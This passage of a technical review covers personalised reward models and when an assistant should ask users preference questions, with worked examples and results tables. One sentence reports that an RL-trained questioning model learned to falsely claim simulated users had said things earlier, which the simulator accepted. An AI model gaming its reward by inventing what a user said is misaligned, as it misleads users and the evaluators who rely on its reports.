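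*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adapts to a person without any person-specific training. A language model generates a possible explanation for each of the person's choices and discards the explanations that lead to wrong predictions. It uses the rest to write a persona, a description of the person. It then selects the most useful past comparisons as examples by testing candidate sets on choices it held back.

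Readable personas can be too general to be informative. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from an AI system, and Ryan and colleagues had a language model judge whether each persona matched the participant's statement. The largest model's personas matched their own participant's statement 56% of the time and a randomly chosen participant's about 47% of the time. Ruth would probably agree with a profile that said she "values clear, practical answers", but so would most other property managers.

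*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that writes a new profile for each situation. The model reads three past comparisons and the current request, then describes the person, lists weighted scoring criteria and scores the responses by them. When one participant asked for music recommendations, it gave creativity 10 points out of 100. For the same person's question about moral responsibility, it dropped creativity and gave 15 points to exploring several viewpoints. In principle this suits Ruth, who wants warmth only when a tenant is upset.

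Zhang and colleagues compared many of these methods on real people from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. All the models in the table have eight billion parameters.

| Method | Chatbot Arena (%) | PRISM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, no history | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| The same with SynthesizeMe | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| Group Preference Optimization | 57.9 | 57.3 |
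| Variational Preference Learning | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| One shared reward model | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| Shared reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 65.3 |

Several personalised methods do worse than a shared model that ignores who is choosing, partly because the shared model can learn from every comparison in both datasets, including those from people who made too few to supply a history. In their own tests, Ryan and colleagues found that adding SynthesizeMe to a shared reward model changed its accuracy by less than the margin of error. They mainly recommend it for language models that haven't been trained as reward models.

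P-GenRM beats the shared model by 5.5 and 2.0 points. Averaging scores from 16 separately written scoring schemes, together with scores based on the histories of eight similar people, raised its accuracy further, to 75.9% and 68.1%. Some of its advantage could come from reasoning in writing before scoring, which would help without any personalisation. But when it used only the eight similar people's histories, its accuracy on PRISM fell to 57.7%, so the person's own history matters. This result doesn't show whether the model uses the labels, which record what the person chose, or only the topics and wording of the drafts.

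### Reversing the labels

Suppose the input shows four comparisons in which Ruth picked the brief draft over the thorough one. If the same eight drafts appear with the thorough ones marked as her picks instead, a model that has learned to infer preferences from choices should change its prediction.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* applies this test to reward models fine-tuned to read four past comparisons from simulated people. The researchers kept only reversals after which every simulated person who fits the altered history would prefer the other response, so a model that was initially correct should always switch. The flip rate, the share of initially correct predictions that change, averaged 14%.

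The history affected the models' predictions. On UF-P-2, including it raised training accuracy from 48.4% to 97.1% for one model and from 49.6% to 99.8% for the other, but the same models scored 53.3% and 51.9% on new questions.

The researchers suspect that the models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions the person had asked before, and the collapse on new questions suggests how this could work. The two people in UF-P-2 want opposite things, so the same pair of responses can appear in training with either answer, and only the history distinguishes the two cases. Each history is a set of four comparisons drawn from a pool of 100, which allows nearly four million different sets. A model can therefore identify each case by its set and memorise the answer that goes with it. In Ruth's case, it would learn that the short draft wins when the history mentions a boiler, a parking space, a deposit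 and a lost key, which would give the right answer in training but wouldn't help with a new message.

Telling the model to infer the person's taste from the labels doesn't reliably help. When researchers added an instruction that did this and explained the labels, the flip rate rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on UF-P-2 but fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on UF-P-4, where accuracy also fell.

Changing the training data might do more. Singh and colleagues draw a new subset of a person's choices each time training returns to that person, so a given answer isn't always paired with the same set. Model size probably matters too. The label-reversal test used models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. When Ryan and colleagues put selected past choices into the prompts of untrained judges, accuracy on PRISM didn't change for a 3-billion-parameter model but rose by 3.4 points for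 one with 70 billion. Larger models may well use the labels better, but good accuracy alone wouldn't show this, because where people mostly agree, a model can be right most of the time without using the labels.

### Writing the labels into the weights

The remedy in *Using Context Is Not Enough* is preference-aligned test-time training, or P-TTT. It brings back a simple inner loop. While the model reads the operator's history, each comparison updates a matrix $W$ inside the network:

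$$W_i = W_{i-1} + \eta\, v\,\big(k_i^+ - k_i^-\big)^\top$$

The vectors $k_i^+$ and $k_i^-$ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, $\eta$ is a step size, and $v$ is a direction derived from the part of the network that produces the final score. The label decides which response enters with a plus sign and which with a minus sign, so the update can't ignore it. For a new response with representation $k$, the history changes the score by an amount proportional to

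$$\eta \sum_i \big(k_i^+ - k_i^-\big)\cdot k$$

A response therefore gains if it resembles the ones the operator chose more than the ones they rejected.

In a version with two numbers per draft, one for brevity and one for thoroughness, Ruth picks a draft represented by (1, 0) over one represented by (0, 1), so the difference is (1, −1). Two new drafts have representations (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8). With $\eta = 0.5$ and everything else scaled to 1, the brief draft's score rises by 0.35 and the thorough one's falls by 0.35. If the shared model had put the thorough draft ahead by 0.2, the brief one now leads by 0.5. If the label were reversed, both score changes would switch sign, and the thorough draft would lead by 0.9.

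The paper proves that, for a single block of the network, reversing every label produces an equal and opposite change in the score margin. The prediction flips only if this change is larger than the shared model's initial margin. If the thorough draft had started 1.0 ahead, it would have stayed ahead with either set of labels. This is one reason the measured flip rate is 78% and not 100%. Another is that the real models apply the update in several layers.

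The outer loop trains the rest of the network to make these updates useful. The table shows accuracy with the smaller of the two models.

| Method | UF-P-2 (%) | UF-P-4 (%) | PersonalLLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Raw comparisons in the input | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| Group Preference Optimization | 50.5 | 55.4 | 50.3 |
| Variational Preference Learning | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
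| PLUS | 51.8 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

Results with the larger model were similar. The two methods that do best on UF-P-2 and PersonalLLM both use the labels to change weights. P-TTT's accuracy on UF-P-2 dropped to 50.1% when the researchers replaced its update with one designed to predict the next word. Once the history is in the weights, the model no longer needs it in the input, which made scoring about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as reading the comparisons each time.

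These people are all simulated and, unlike real people, never make mistakes. P-TTT gives every comparison full weight, so a mistake counts as much as a considered choice. The gradient step in Omar's example instead multiplied the update by how surprising his choice was. P-TTT's updates also add up, so two hundred similar choices would move the scores fifty times as far as the four used in training, unless the step size shrinks. A high flip rate shows that a model responds to the operator's choices, but with a real operator, the model should also resist changing its forecast because of one careless click.

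### Why the gains shrink with real people

The same methods gain far more over a shared model when the people are simulated, as in UF-P-2, than when they are real, as in PRISM. Meta Reward Modeling gained 20 points on UF-P-2 but 0.9 on PRISM. In Nam and colleagues' tests, PLUS gained 11 points on UF-P-2 and 3 on PRISM. Variational Preference Learning had perfect accuracy on the cats and dogs test, where a shared model can do no better than chance, but gained only 0.6 points on PRISM. P-TTT had the largest gain on UF-P-2, at 25 points, but has no results with real people.

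Simulated people with opposite preferences make personalisation look easier in several ways. Suppose a personalised model correctly identifies which side a person is on 80% of the time when people disagree, and that both it and the shared model are always right when people agree. In the first row of the table below, people split evenly on every pair and always choose according to their taste. Each later row adds one realistic complication to the row above.

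| Test | Shared model (%) | Personalised model (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People split evenly on every pair | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| They split on only a fifth of pairs | 90 | 96 | 6 |
| On those pairs, they depart from their usual answer 14% of the time | 90 | 94.3 | 4.3 |
| The model identifies their side only 60% of the time | 90 | 91.4 | 1.4 |

The first complication matters most. Datasets such as UF-P-2 leave out the pairs on which everyone agrees, and a shared model does well on those pairs. The 14% comes from the comparisons in the kidney study that divided participants. Simulated people choose more consistently than real ones. After Singh and colleagues refined their personas, a typical choice was about as uncertain as the flip of a coin that lands heads 97% of the time. The last row reflects that real tastes don't come in two known types, so a few comparisons identify them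 less well.

An average gain of 1.4 points can still be worth having. In the last row, it reflects a gain of 7 points on the pairs people disagree about, which are the drafts where Ruth needs an assistant that knows her. Studies could show such gains by reporting accuracy on those pairs separately.

### When to choose a model that reads

These models suit preferences that depend on details in the text, such as Ruth's formality with one tenant. A few weights on shared functions can't express such preferences. The models can also learn from data other than comparisons. When Nam and colleagues gave PLUS ordinary conversations instead of labelled pairs, it scored 68.3% on UF-P-2, close to its usual result, though the people were again simulated. An email assistant could start from the replies Ruth sent before she installed it.

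Written summaries are the practical choice when a company can use a language model only through an outside provider and can't change its weights. A summary is easy to reuse with another model, and the operator can read and correct it. Before relying on one, the developer should check that predictions get worse when the model receives someone else's summary, because Ruth would also approve a description that fits everybody.

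If the company controls the weights and has plenty of labelled comparisons, a method that uses the labels to update the weights is less likely to rely on shortcuts than a model that reads them as input. The two approaches can be combined, with a few adapted weights capturing the operator's general taste and a written summary covering the exceptions.

Every version needs a shared model to fall back on. On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM scored 59.8% with one past comparison and 64.6% with two, both below the shared model's 67.2%, and exceeded it only with a third. For an operator like Omar, who has made just one or two choices, the assistant would do better to use the shared model's forecast and ask him another question.

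## Choosing which questions to ask and when to stop asking

Omar has made one or two choices between drafts, and the assistant is about to ask him for another. Some pairs would reveal much more about his preferences than others. At some point, another answer stops being worth the interruption, and the assistant should just send a draft.

### Expected information gain

Expected information gain is the average amount by which the answer to a question will reduce the model's uncertainty about the operator. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. If something happens with probability $p$, its entropy is

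$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certainty.

The obvious way to compute the gain is to work out the updated beliefs after every possible answer to every candidate question, which is slow. Houlsby and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the gain in terms of predicted answers. With a list of known kinds of people, it becomes

$$\text{gain} = h\Big(\sum_k \pi_k p_k\Big) - \sum_k \pi_k\, h(p_k)$$

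where $\pi_k$ is the probability that the operator is of kind $k$ and $p_k$ is the chance that someone of that kind picks the first draft. The first term is the model's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the model knew which kind of person was answering. The gain is therefore largest when each kind of person would answer confidently but the kinds disagree with each other.

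Before Omar answers, the model assigns a probability of 0.42 to him picking a thorough draft over a brief one, so his answer has an entropy of 0.98 bits. The entropy is 0.53 bits for a (2, 0) or (0, 2) person and 1 bit for a (1, 1) person, which averages 0.62 bits when weighted by the probability of each kind. The expected information gain is therefore 0.98 − 0.62, or 0.36 bits. The model starts with 1.49 bits of uncertainty about which of the three kinds of person Omar is, so one answer removes about a quarter of it on average.

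Now suppose the assistant shows him a draft that is both brief and thorough next to one that is neither. All three kinds of people pick the better draft 88% of the time. Both terms are 0.53 bits and the gain is zero, because the answer doesn't help tell the kinds apart.

Picking the most informative next question doesn't always produce the most informative sequence. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to plan several questions ahead, simulating possible questions and answers and exploring the promising branches further. The aim is to learn as much as possible before people get tired and lose interest. But Houlsby and colleagues note that choosing one question at a time can be close to optimal, and it requires much less computation.

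### Better priors for new operators

These calculations require a prior. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) learn one from people whose full preferences they already know. Their system, CAPE, learns which preferences about answers tend to go together, then asks a new person five questions. It might ask about formal definitions after someone says they dislike a conversational tone, or about humour if they like it.

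In tests with simulated people on four sets of reasoning problems, answers based on CAPE's predictions scored 80.8% on average, where 0% is the score of a generic answer and 100% is the score of an answer written with full knowledge of the person's preferences. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask its own questions scored 68.5%. Using the average person's preferences and asking nothing scored about 75.5%, so most of the benefit came from knowing what people prefer on average, and CAPE's five questions added only about five points. Choosing the questions carefully mattered even less, as five chosen questions worked about as well as six random ones.

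The language model did badly because it received a reward only at the end of each conversation, which didn't show which questions had helped. On maths problems, it asked everyone the same questions. When Bose and colleagues made the simulated people more talkative, the model learned to claim they had said things earlier that they hadn't, and the simulator responded as if they had.

A company with no data on earlier users can get a prior from a language model. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model to estimate a new user's trade-offs in familiar units, such as how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour. The method converts these estimates into weights, which it updates as the person makes choices. On seven datasets, this prior predicted people's first choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than a prior with no information. Measured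 by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, it helped as much as surveying roughly 6 to 40 people. Measured by accuracy, it was equivalent to surveying at most about six people on all datasets but one. The method therefore mainly helps the first few users of a new service.

The language model was also far too confident. The ranges it gave would have needed to be about 16 times as wide, so Arcanjo and colleagues set the spread of the prior themselves. An overconfident prior is especially harmful when choosing questions because it makes every question look useless.

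Like Puech and colleagues' tutor, other systems learn about the population as they go. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes each new user as a mixture of earlier users and adjusts the mixture after each comparison.

### Training a network to ask

With Gaussian-process models, the calculations between questions can keep people waiting. *PABBO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces these calculations with a trained network. The network takes the comparisons so far and a set of candidate options, then scores every possible pair of candidates as the next question, which means 32,640 pairs for 256 candidates.

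The network trains on artificial preference functions, so every option's true score is available during training. After each question, the reward is the score of the best option shown so far. Training maximises the total reward over the whole sequence, with later rewards counting for less, so the network can learn to choose a question that helps only later. The network also learns to predict the results of other comparisons, so it can learn what preferences look like before it has to choose questions.

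PABBO was on average 12 times as fast as the fastest Gaussian-process method and ranked first or second on artificial test functions. On datasets of preferences for sweets and sushi, it came second and third, and its results varied widely between runs. The sushi scores were averages over many people, so that test measured how quickly PABBO could find the average person's favourite.

PABBO is designed to find one very good option, which suits someone choosing a restaurant for tonight. An email assistant has to write hundreds of different messages, so it needs to learn preferences that carry over between them. Zhang and colleagues also point out that PABBO doesn't model the person making the comparisons.

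The human answering the comparisons will sometimes make mistakes. In a game of twenty questions, a player who crosses out every candidate that conflicts with an answer will lose the right one after a single wrong answer. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces ANOLE, a method designed to tolerate such mistakes. ANOLE starts with a pool of possible goals for a simulated robot. A model trained on earlier tasks predicts how someone with each goal would answer each comparison, and ANOLE counts how often the predictions for each goal disagree with the real answers.

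ANOLE drops a candidate only when it disagrees with more than a fixed number of answers. Until then, the candidate's weight is the number of ways the remaining answers could match or contradict it without passing that limit. Suppose the limit is two and three questions remain. A candidate with no disagreements so far has a weight of 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, because none, one or two of the remaining answers could be wrong. A candidate with one disagreement has a weight of 1 + 3 = 4, and one with two has a weight of 1. ANOLE asks the question whose two possible answers split the total weight most evenly. The total is called Berlekamp's volume, after a 1968 idea about sending messages over unreliable channels.

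A learner that must tolerate wrong answers needs to ask many more questions. Ten reliable answers can identify one of 1,024 candidates. If up to two of the ten may be wrong, each candidate is compatible with 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences of answers, so ten questions can reliably distinguish at most 18 candidates.

In tests with ten questions and a 20% chance of a wrong answer to each, ANOLE did better than random questions and the crossing-out method. When there were no wrong answers, crossing out worked as well as ANOLE. Ren and colleagues set the limit on wrong answers at two, although at a 20% error rate, ten answers include three or more wrong ones about a third of the time.

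In a further test on three tasks, a human participant made mistakes only 6.2% of the time. At that rate, ten answers would contain more than two mistakes about 2% of the time. But the participant judged clips against a goal the researchers had assigned, which is probably easier than judging by one's own taste.

### When to ask and when to act

Suppose Omar needs to send a reply now. The assistant can send its best guess, or it can show him two drafts and send the one he picks. Asking costs one question but gets him the draft he would choose, so the assistant should ask when

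$$P(\text{error}) \times \text{cost of an error} > \text{cost of a question}$$

The table measures costs in questions. Omar picks the thorough draft each time, as before.

| What the model knows about Omar | Chance that its best guess is wrong | Expected cost of guessing if an error costs 4 | Expected cost if an error costs 20 | Information gain from asking (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 0.42 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 0.36 |
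| One answer | 0.32 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 0.26 |
| Two answers | 0.20 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 0.12 |
| He is certainly a (0, 2) person | 0.12 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0 |

If an error is as bad as four questions, the assistant asks Omar twice and then stops. If it is as bad as twenty, the assistant never stops asking, because even someone who is certainly a (0, 2) person picks the brief draft 12% of the time, and that risk alone is worse than asking another question. In this example, the assistant can stop only if an error is less bad than about eight questions.

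Whether the assistant should keep asking depends on why Omar sometimes picks the brief draft. He may have a good reason that the model doesn't capture, in which case the assistant can only find out which draft he wants by showing him both. But if those picks are slips, asking gives him the wrong draft 12% of the time, and he would be better off if the assistant sent the thorough one without asking. A more careful rule multiplies the harm of an error by how much asking reduces the chance of one. That reduction can't be calculated from the Bradley–Terry model, because it gives the same probabilities whether Omar has a good reason or is making a mistake.

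Counting errors also exaggerates how much a wrong prediction matters to a (1, 1) manager, who likes both drafts equally. The model can't predict her choice, so under this rule she keeps getting questions about a decision that makes no difference to her.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, avoid that problem by measuring how good the outcome is instead of counting errors. The value of a question $q$ is the expected score of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected score of the best action now:

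$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid y] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

Here $y$ is a possible answer, $a$ is an action and $U(a)$ is its score for this person. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value outweighs the burden of asking it, and otherwise acts.

An answer helps with a decision only if it could change that decision. Suppose the assistant can ask Omar about practice pairs of drafts before it writes a real email. With the scores from the three-kinds example, his first answer is worth 0.41 points to that email and his second is worth 0.10. A third would still provide 0.12 bits of information, but it is worth nothing to the email because the assistant would send a thorough draft whichever draft he picked.

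Dong and colleagues used language models to estimate the probabilities and simulate the answers. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It needed no confidence threshold, which the alternatives had to tune for each task. In a case study, it kept asking questions for longer when making a diagnosis than when guessing an animal, because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much.

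It did worse when questions were expensive. These are the scores on a mix of animal guessing and diagnosis with one of the two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asking nothing) |

An agent with accurate estimates would have asked nothing in the last row and scored zero. The model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

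### Answers that help with later decisions

A question can be worth asking even when the penalty for asking exceeds the answer's benefit on the current task. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent program that doesn't know which seat someone likes. Asking carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing the answer improves each booking by 0.05. A program that considers one booking at a time will never ask, but after four bookings the total benefit exceeds the penalty. The value of a question should therefore be its expected benefit added up over all the tasks that will use the answer, minus the penalty for asking once. The paper also subtracts a penalty for disclosing sensitive information. Omar's second answer is similar. It improves each email by 0.10 points, so a question with a penalty of 0.3 points is worth asking for four emails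 but not for one.

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated users with 27 attributes each, about half of them hidden at first. Over 20 tasks, about a third of the preferences that were worth asking about and within budget would not have justified a question on any single task. The new method asked about 80.3% of these, compared with 5.1% for a rule that considered only the current task.

The overall benefit was much smaller. Over ten tasks, the new method had a net score of 6.76, compared with 6.66 for the current-task rule. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The new method also seems to ask too many questions. A planner that knew all the answers and future tasks asked about only 44.9% of the same preferences.

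That planner lost nothing by waiting until a task first needed the answer. An assistant can therefore wait until Ruth has to contact a plumber before asking what she looks for in one, as long as it counts the answer's value for later plumbing jobs when deciding whether to ask.

Asking no questions scored 6.29, better than asking every question (4.92) or letting a language model with 8 billion parameters pick the facts that seemed most worth knowing (5.63). That model asked about 11 questions per user, and about three-quarters of them were useless.

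### Questions that are hard to answer

The most informative question in theory may be one that nobody can answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to move, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. To halve the range, the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but the two speeds look the same. The paper also proves that volume removal, a popular way of choosing questions, can do even worse, because it treats two identical options as an ideal question. In Omar's case, it would score two identical drafts 0.50 and the brief and thorough pair only 0.49.

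Information gain mostly avoids this because its second term subtracts the person's own uncertainty. When the drafts are identical, the model and Omar each have 1 bit of uncertainty about his answer, so the gain is zero. In simulations and a study with a physical robot, Bıyık and colleagues found that people considered questions chosen by information gain easier, and that the robot learned faster from them. They also let people answer "About Equal" and give each question a cost, which can reflect how long it takes to answer or how hard it is to interpret. The robot stops when no question's information gain exceeds its cost.

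A question can also be easy to answer but unrealistic. An assistant might learn a lot by asking Ruth to choose between a two-word reply and a full page, but she would never send either, and her answer may not apply to the drafts she does send. The simplest remedy is to compare only drafts that are good enough to send, so that each answer also gives her an email to send.

### When the assumed choice model is wrong

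Information gain depends on the model's own predictions, so it can't be used to find useful questions about things the model doesn't represent. Priya cares only about warmth, but none of the three kinds of people in the model do, so asking her to compare two drafts that differ only in warmth has a calculated gain of zero. The assistant would keep asking her about brevity and thoroughness, although one question about warmth would be far more useful.

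Keswani and colleagues tested how well active selection, which uses earlier answers to choose the next question, works when its assumptions fail. They simulated people making moral choices and compared two active methods with random questions, using up to 50 comparisons per person. The results below are for the Bayesian method, which uses information gain and generally did better than the other active method.

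| What goes wrong | Bayesian selection compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Preferences change partway, with 5 features | Often better again within 10 to 20 comparisons |
| Preferences change after 20 or 30 comparisons, with 10 features | Often no better, sometimes worse |
| The person uses features the model lacks | The more features are missing, the smaller the advantage |
| The person wavers between options they value about equally | Still better |
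| The person's standards vary from one answer to the next | No better, unless the variation is small |

Active selection can do worse than random selection because it uses earlier answers to choose later questions. If those answers reflect preferences the person has since dropped, they skew both the model and its choice of further questions. Keswani and colleagues recommend finding out how stable and complex people's preferences are before relying on active selection.

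*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) presents a statistical method that collects comparisons adaptively, then corrects for bias when using them to choose the best option in each situation. The correction makes the result less sensitive to errors in the assumed model. The paper applies the method to choosing which AI model should handle a prompt, where many comparisons are available. The correction probably can't do much with ten answers from one person.

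For an email assistant, a simpler safeguard is to choose a few pairs at random. Some of Priya's pairs would then differ mainly in warmth, and if she kept picking the warmer draft, the developer would know that the model was missing something.

### When people stop reading

Dong and colleagues warn that too many questions can frustrate people and erode their trust. People may also start clicking without reading. If half of Omar's answers were coin flips, his first answer would provide 0.08 bits of information instead of 0.36, even if the model accounted for this.

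If the model doesn't allow for unread clicks, it can treat them as agreement. Suppose the assistant always puts the draft it predicts people will choose on the left. A new manager wants thorough drafts, but the prior favours brief ones, and she clicks the left-hand draft twice without reading. The probability that she is a (0, 2) person drops from 30% to 1%. The model's estimated chance of error is now 17%, so if an error counts as much as four questions, it stops asking and sends her brief drafts.

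Dong and colleagues suggest heavily penalizing unnecessary interruptions and letting people decline to answer. Some operators also mind interruptions more than others. Showing the drafts in random order would help, because clicks made without reading then add noise instead of confirming the model's guess. To detect these clicks, the assistant can occasionally repeat a comparison with the drafts swapped. If an operator keeps choosing the same side, the assistant should give those answers less weight and ask less often, because asking more would encourage the habit.

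## Predicting choices in new kinds of decisions

By the tenth week, the assistant has a good record of how Ruth answers tenants about repairs. But it will keep facing decisions that differ from those in the record in at least four ways.

| What is new | Example | What the assistant has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| The options | The company switches to a better language model, and its drafts read differently from any that Ruth has compared | Which of the new drafts she would pick |
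| The subject | A tenant asks for a rent reduction | Whether she writes about money the way she writes about boilers |
| The task | The assistant has to choose a plumber | Whether anything in her taste in emails applies to plumbers |
| The situation | A tribunal asks for a full account of a repair | Whether her preference for short replies should apply at all |

In the tribunal case, Ruth still likes short replies, but a short one would harm her. (A change in the preference itself is a separate problem.) A model can handle one of these kinds of novelty well and fail at another, so a test of one is weak evidence about the rest.

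### New options

A reward model learns from the options that people compared, and those options can go out of date. *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in ordinary language-model training. As a language model learns to write responses that score well, its responses become less like the ones people judged, and the reward model starts giving different responses nearly the same score. Something similar could happen to Ruth's assistant after the switch to a better language model.

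Their method, MetaRM, uses the new responses without asking anyone to label them. At each training step, it takes several new responses $s_1, \dots, s_k$ to the same prompt and measures how far apart their scores are:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(|r_\theta(x, s_i) - r_\theta(x, s_j)|\big)$$

It then temporarily moves the weights in the direction that spreads these scores out, giving $\theta' = \theta + \eta\nabla J(\theta)$. It computes the usual Bradley–Terry loss at $\theta'$ on the old labelled comparisons and applies its gradient to the original weights $\theta$. The aim is to learn most from the old comparisons that help tell the new responses apart.

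People compared the resulting language model with a conventionally trained one on 100 prompts per dataset. On a helpfulness dataset, they preferred the new model 67% of the time and the conventional one 5%, with ties making up the rest. On a harmlessness dataset, the figures were 58% and 18%. The lead was smaller on prompts from datasets the reward model wasn't trained on, at 39% to 18% for helpfulness and 40% to 26% for harmlessness. Repeating the process helped for three rounds on dialogue and four on summarisation, after which results got worse.

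The new responses have no labels, so when the method widens the gaps between their scores, it can rely only on the old comparisons to score the better response higher. It also models the preferences of a crowd. For Ruth, it might keep the scores of the new drafts from bunching together, but the assistant would still need a few comparisons from her to learn whether she likes the new style.

### New subjects

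*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell what a particular person wants in an answer to a new question. It uses a dataset that pairs each question with the asker's earlier questions and about five personal criteria for a good answer. For example, someone asking about a problem at work might want the answer to include advice on talking to their supervisor. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that met the criteria and one that avoided them. The resulting 2,830 pairs, each for a different person, cover arts, lifestyle and society.

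Five annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers had the unsatisfactory ones rewritten. On the personal criteria, the preferred answers averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general, averaging between 4.30 and 4.72 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, compared with 4.89 to 4.99 for the preferred ones. A model can therefore do better than chance without knowing anything about the person. Simple classifiers given only features of style, such as how often small words like "the" appeared, were right 61% to 65% of the time.

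The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 72.4% on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. In the main test, the general-purpose models received no information about the person, so these scores measure general good sense, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that models are bad at using personal information. Gemini had also written the answers, which may have helped it. When it received the true criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. The pairs are therefore easy to judge when the person's criteria are given, and the hard part is inferring those criteria from the person's history.

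Attempts to use people's history were not very successful. Adding their earlier questions to the input made general reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to predict each person's criteria from those questions, then giving the criteria to the reward model, worked better. Ma and colleagues also trained several personalised reward models on Chatbot Arena and tested them on the new pairs. The best score was 70.5% with a description of the person and 71.2% without one. The researchers had to adapt these methods because the benchmark has only one question per person and no past comparisons, so the results may understate how well the methods work with a real record of choices. The general models tested included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger ones have since come out.

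Stating a preference as a rule is a more direct way to carry it to a new subject. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) does this with a system called CLIPR. A language model reads sample requests and their possible actions, but not the right answers. It looks for differences between the actions that the person hasn't yet given a view on, and asks about them. It then turns the conversation into numbered rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". When later mistakes lead it to propose new rules, it keeps them only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions the person has judged since the last change.

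In tests with simulated people, CLIPR made the right choice for 83.3% of ambiguous kitchen requests. GATE, an earlier system that asks similar questions but works from the raw conversation, was right for 64.0%. Rules that one language model wrote usually worked with another, so a company could probably change models without questioning everyone again.

The study with 30 real participants is more informative about transfer. After up to five questions, each system made choices in familiar kitchen scenarios and in new scenarios with different objects, different company or no kitchen.

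| System | Familiar scenarios (%) | New scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 84.0 | 87.3 |
| GATE | 69.5 | 85.3 |
| CIPHER, which learns from corrections | 61.4 | 80.5 |

CLIPR was clearly ahead of GATE only in the familiar scenarios. Hyk and Saisubramanian don't report its two-point lead in the new ones as statistically significant. All three systems did better in the new scenarios, which were probably easier. Both sets tested the same seven preferences, so the results suggest that a preference someone has already stated applies well to new objects and wording. Ruth's rule about answering in the first line would probably work for rent as well as for repairs. But if she also wants a more formal tone when she writes about money, a system couldn't learn that from her repair emails.

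### New tasks

Predicting which plumber someone will choose is harder because plumbers have different features from emails. A learner can still use its experience of other tasks if it has learned how those tasks relate to each other. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) describes a system called POEM that learns a map of tasks. One network turns each training task into a point on the map, and another turns any point into behaviour for a robot. Training arranges the points so that someone who wants task $T$ done should prefer the behaviour suited to task $T_1$ over that suited to $T_2$ exactly when $T_1$ is closer to $T$.

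Suppose the tasks are to run at different speeds between 0 and 8 metres per second, and a new person wants 3.2. The system shows them a robot running at 2 and one running at 6. The person picks 2, which rules out every speed above 4, the midpoint. Next they pick 3 over 1, which rules out everything below 2. Then they pick 3.5 over 2.5, which leaves the range from 3 to 4. Three answers cut the range to an eighth of its original width without the person having to name a speed. POEM chooses each pair so that either answer eliminates as many candidates as possible.

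Xu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, the system's guess converges to the right task if the answers contain no errors. They tested the system on simulated robots that ran at a set speed, moved in a set direction or handled objects, with up to ten comparisons per task, and report large improvements over other methods. *PrefO2O* (2026) aims to transfer preferences from labelled tasks, including tasks for a different robot body, without any comparisons on the new task.

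POEM's proof assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. A task that changes only the running speed meets this assumption. If a system built its map only from emails, no point on the map would suit a choice between plumbers, but the system would still pick the nearest one. An assistant that has to choose tradespeople therefore needs training on how other managers chose theirs, ideally managers whose emails it has also seen.

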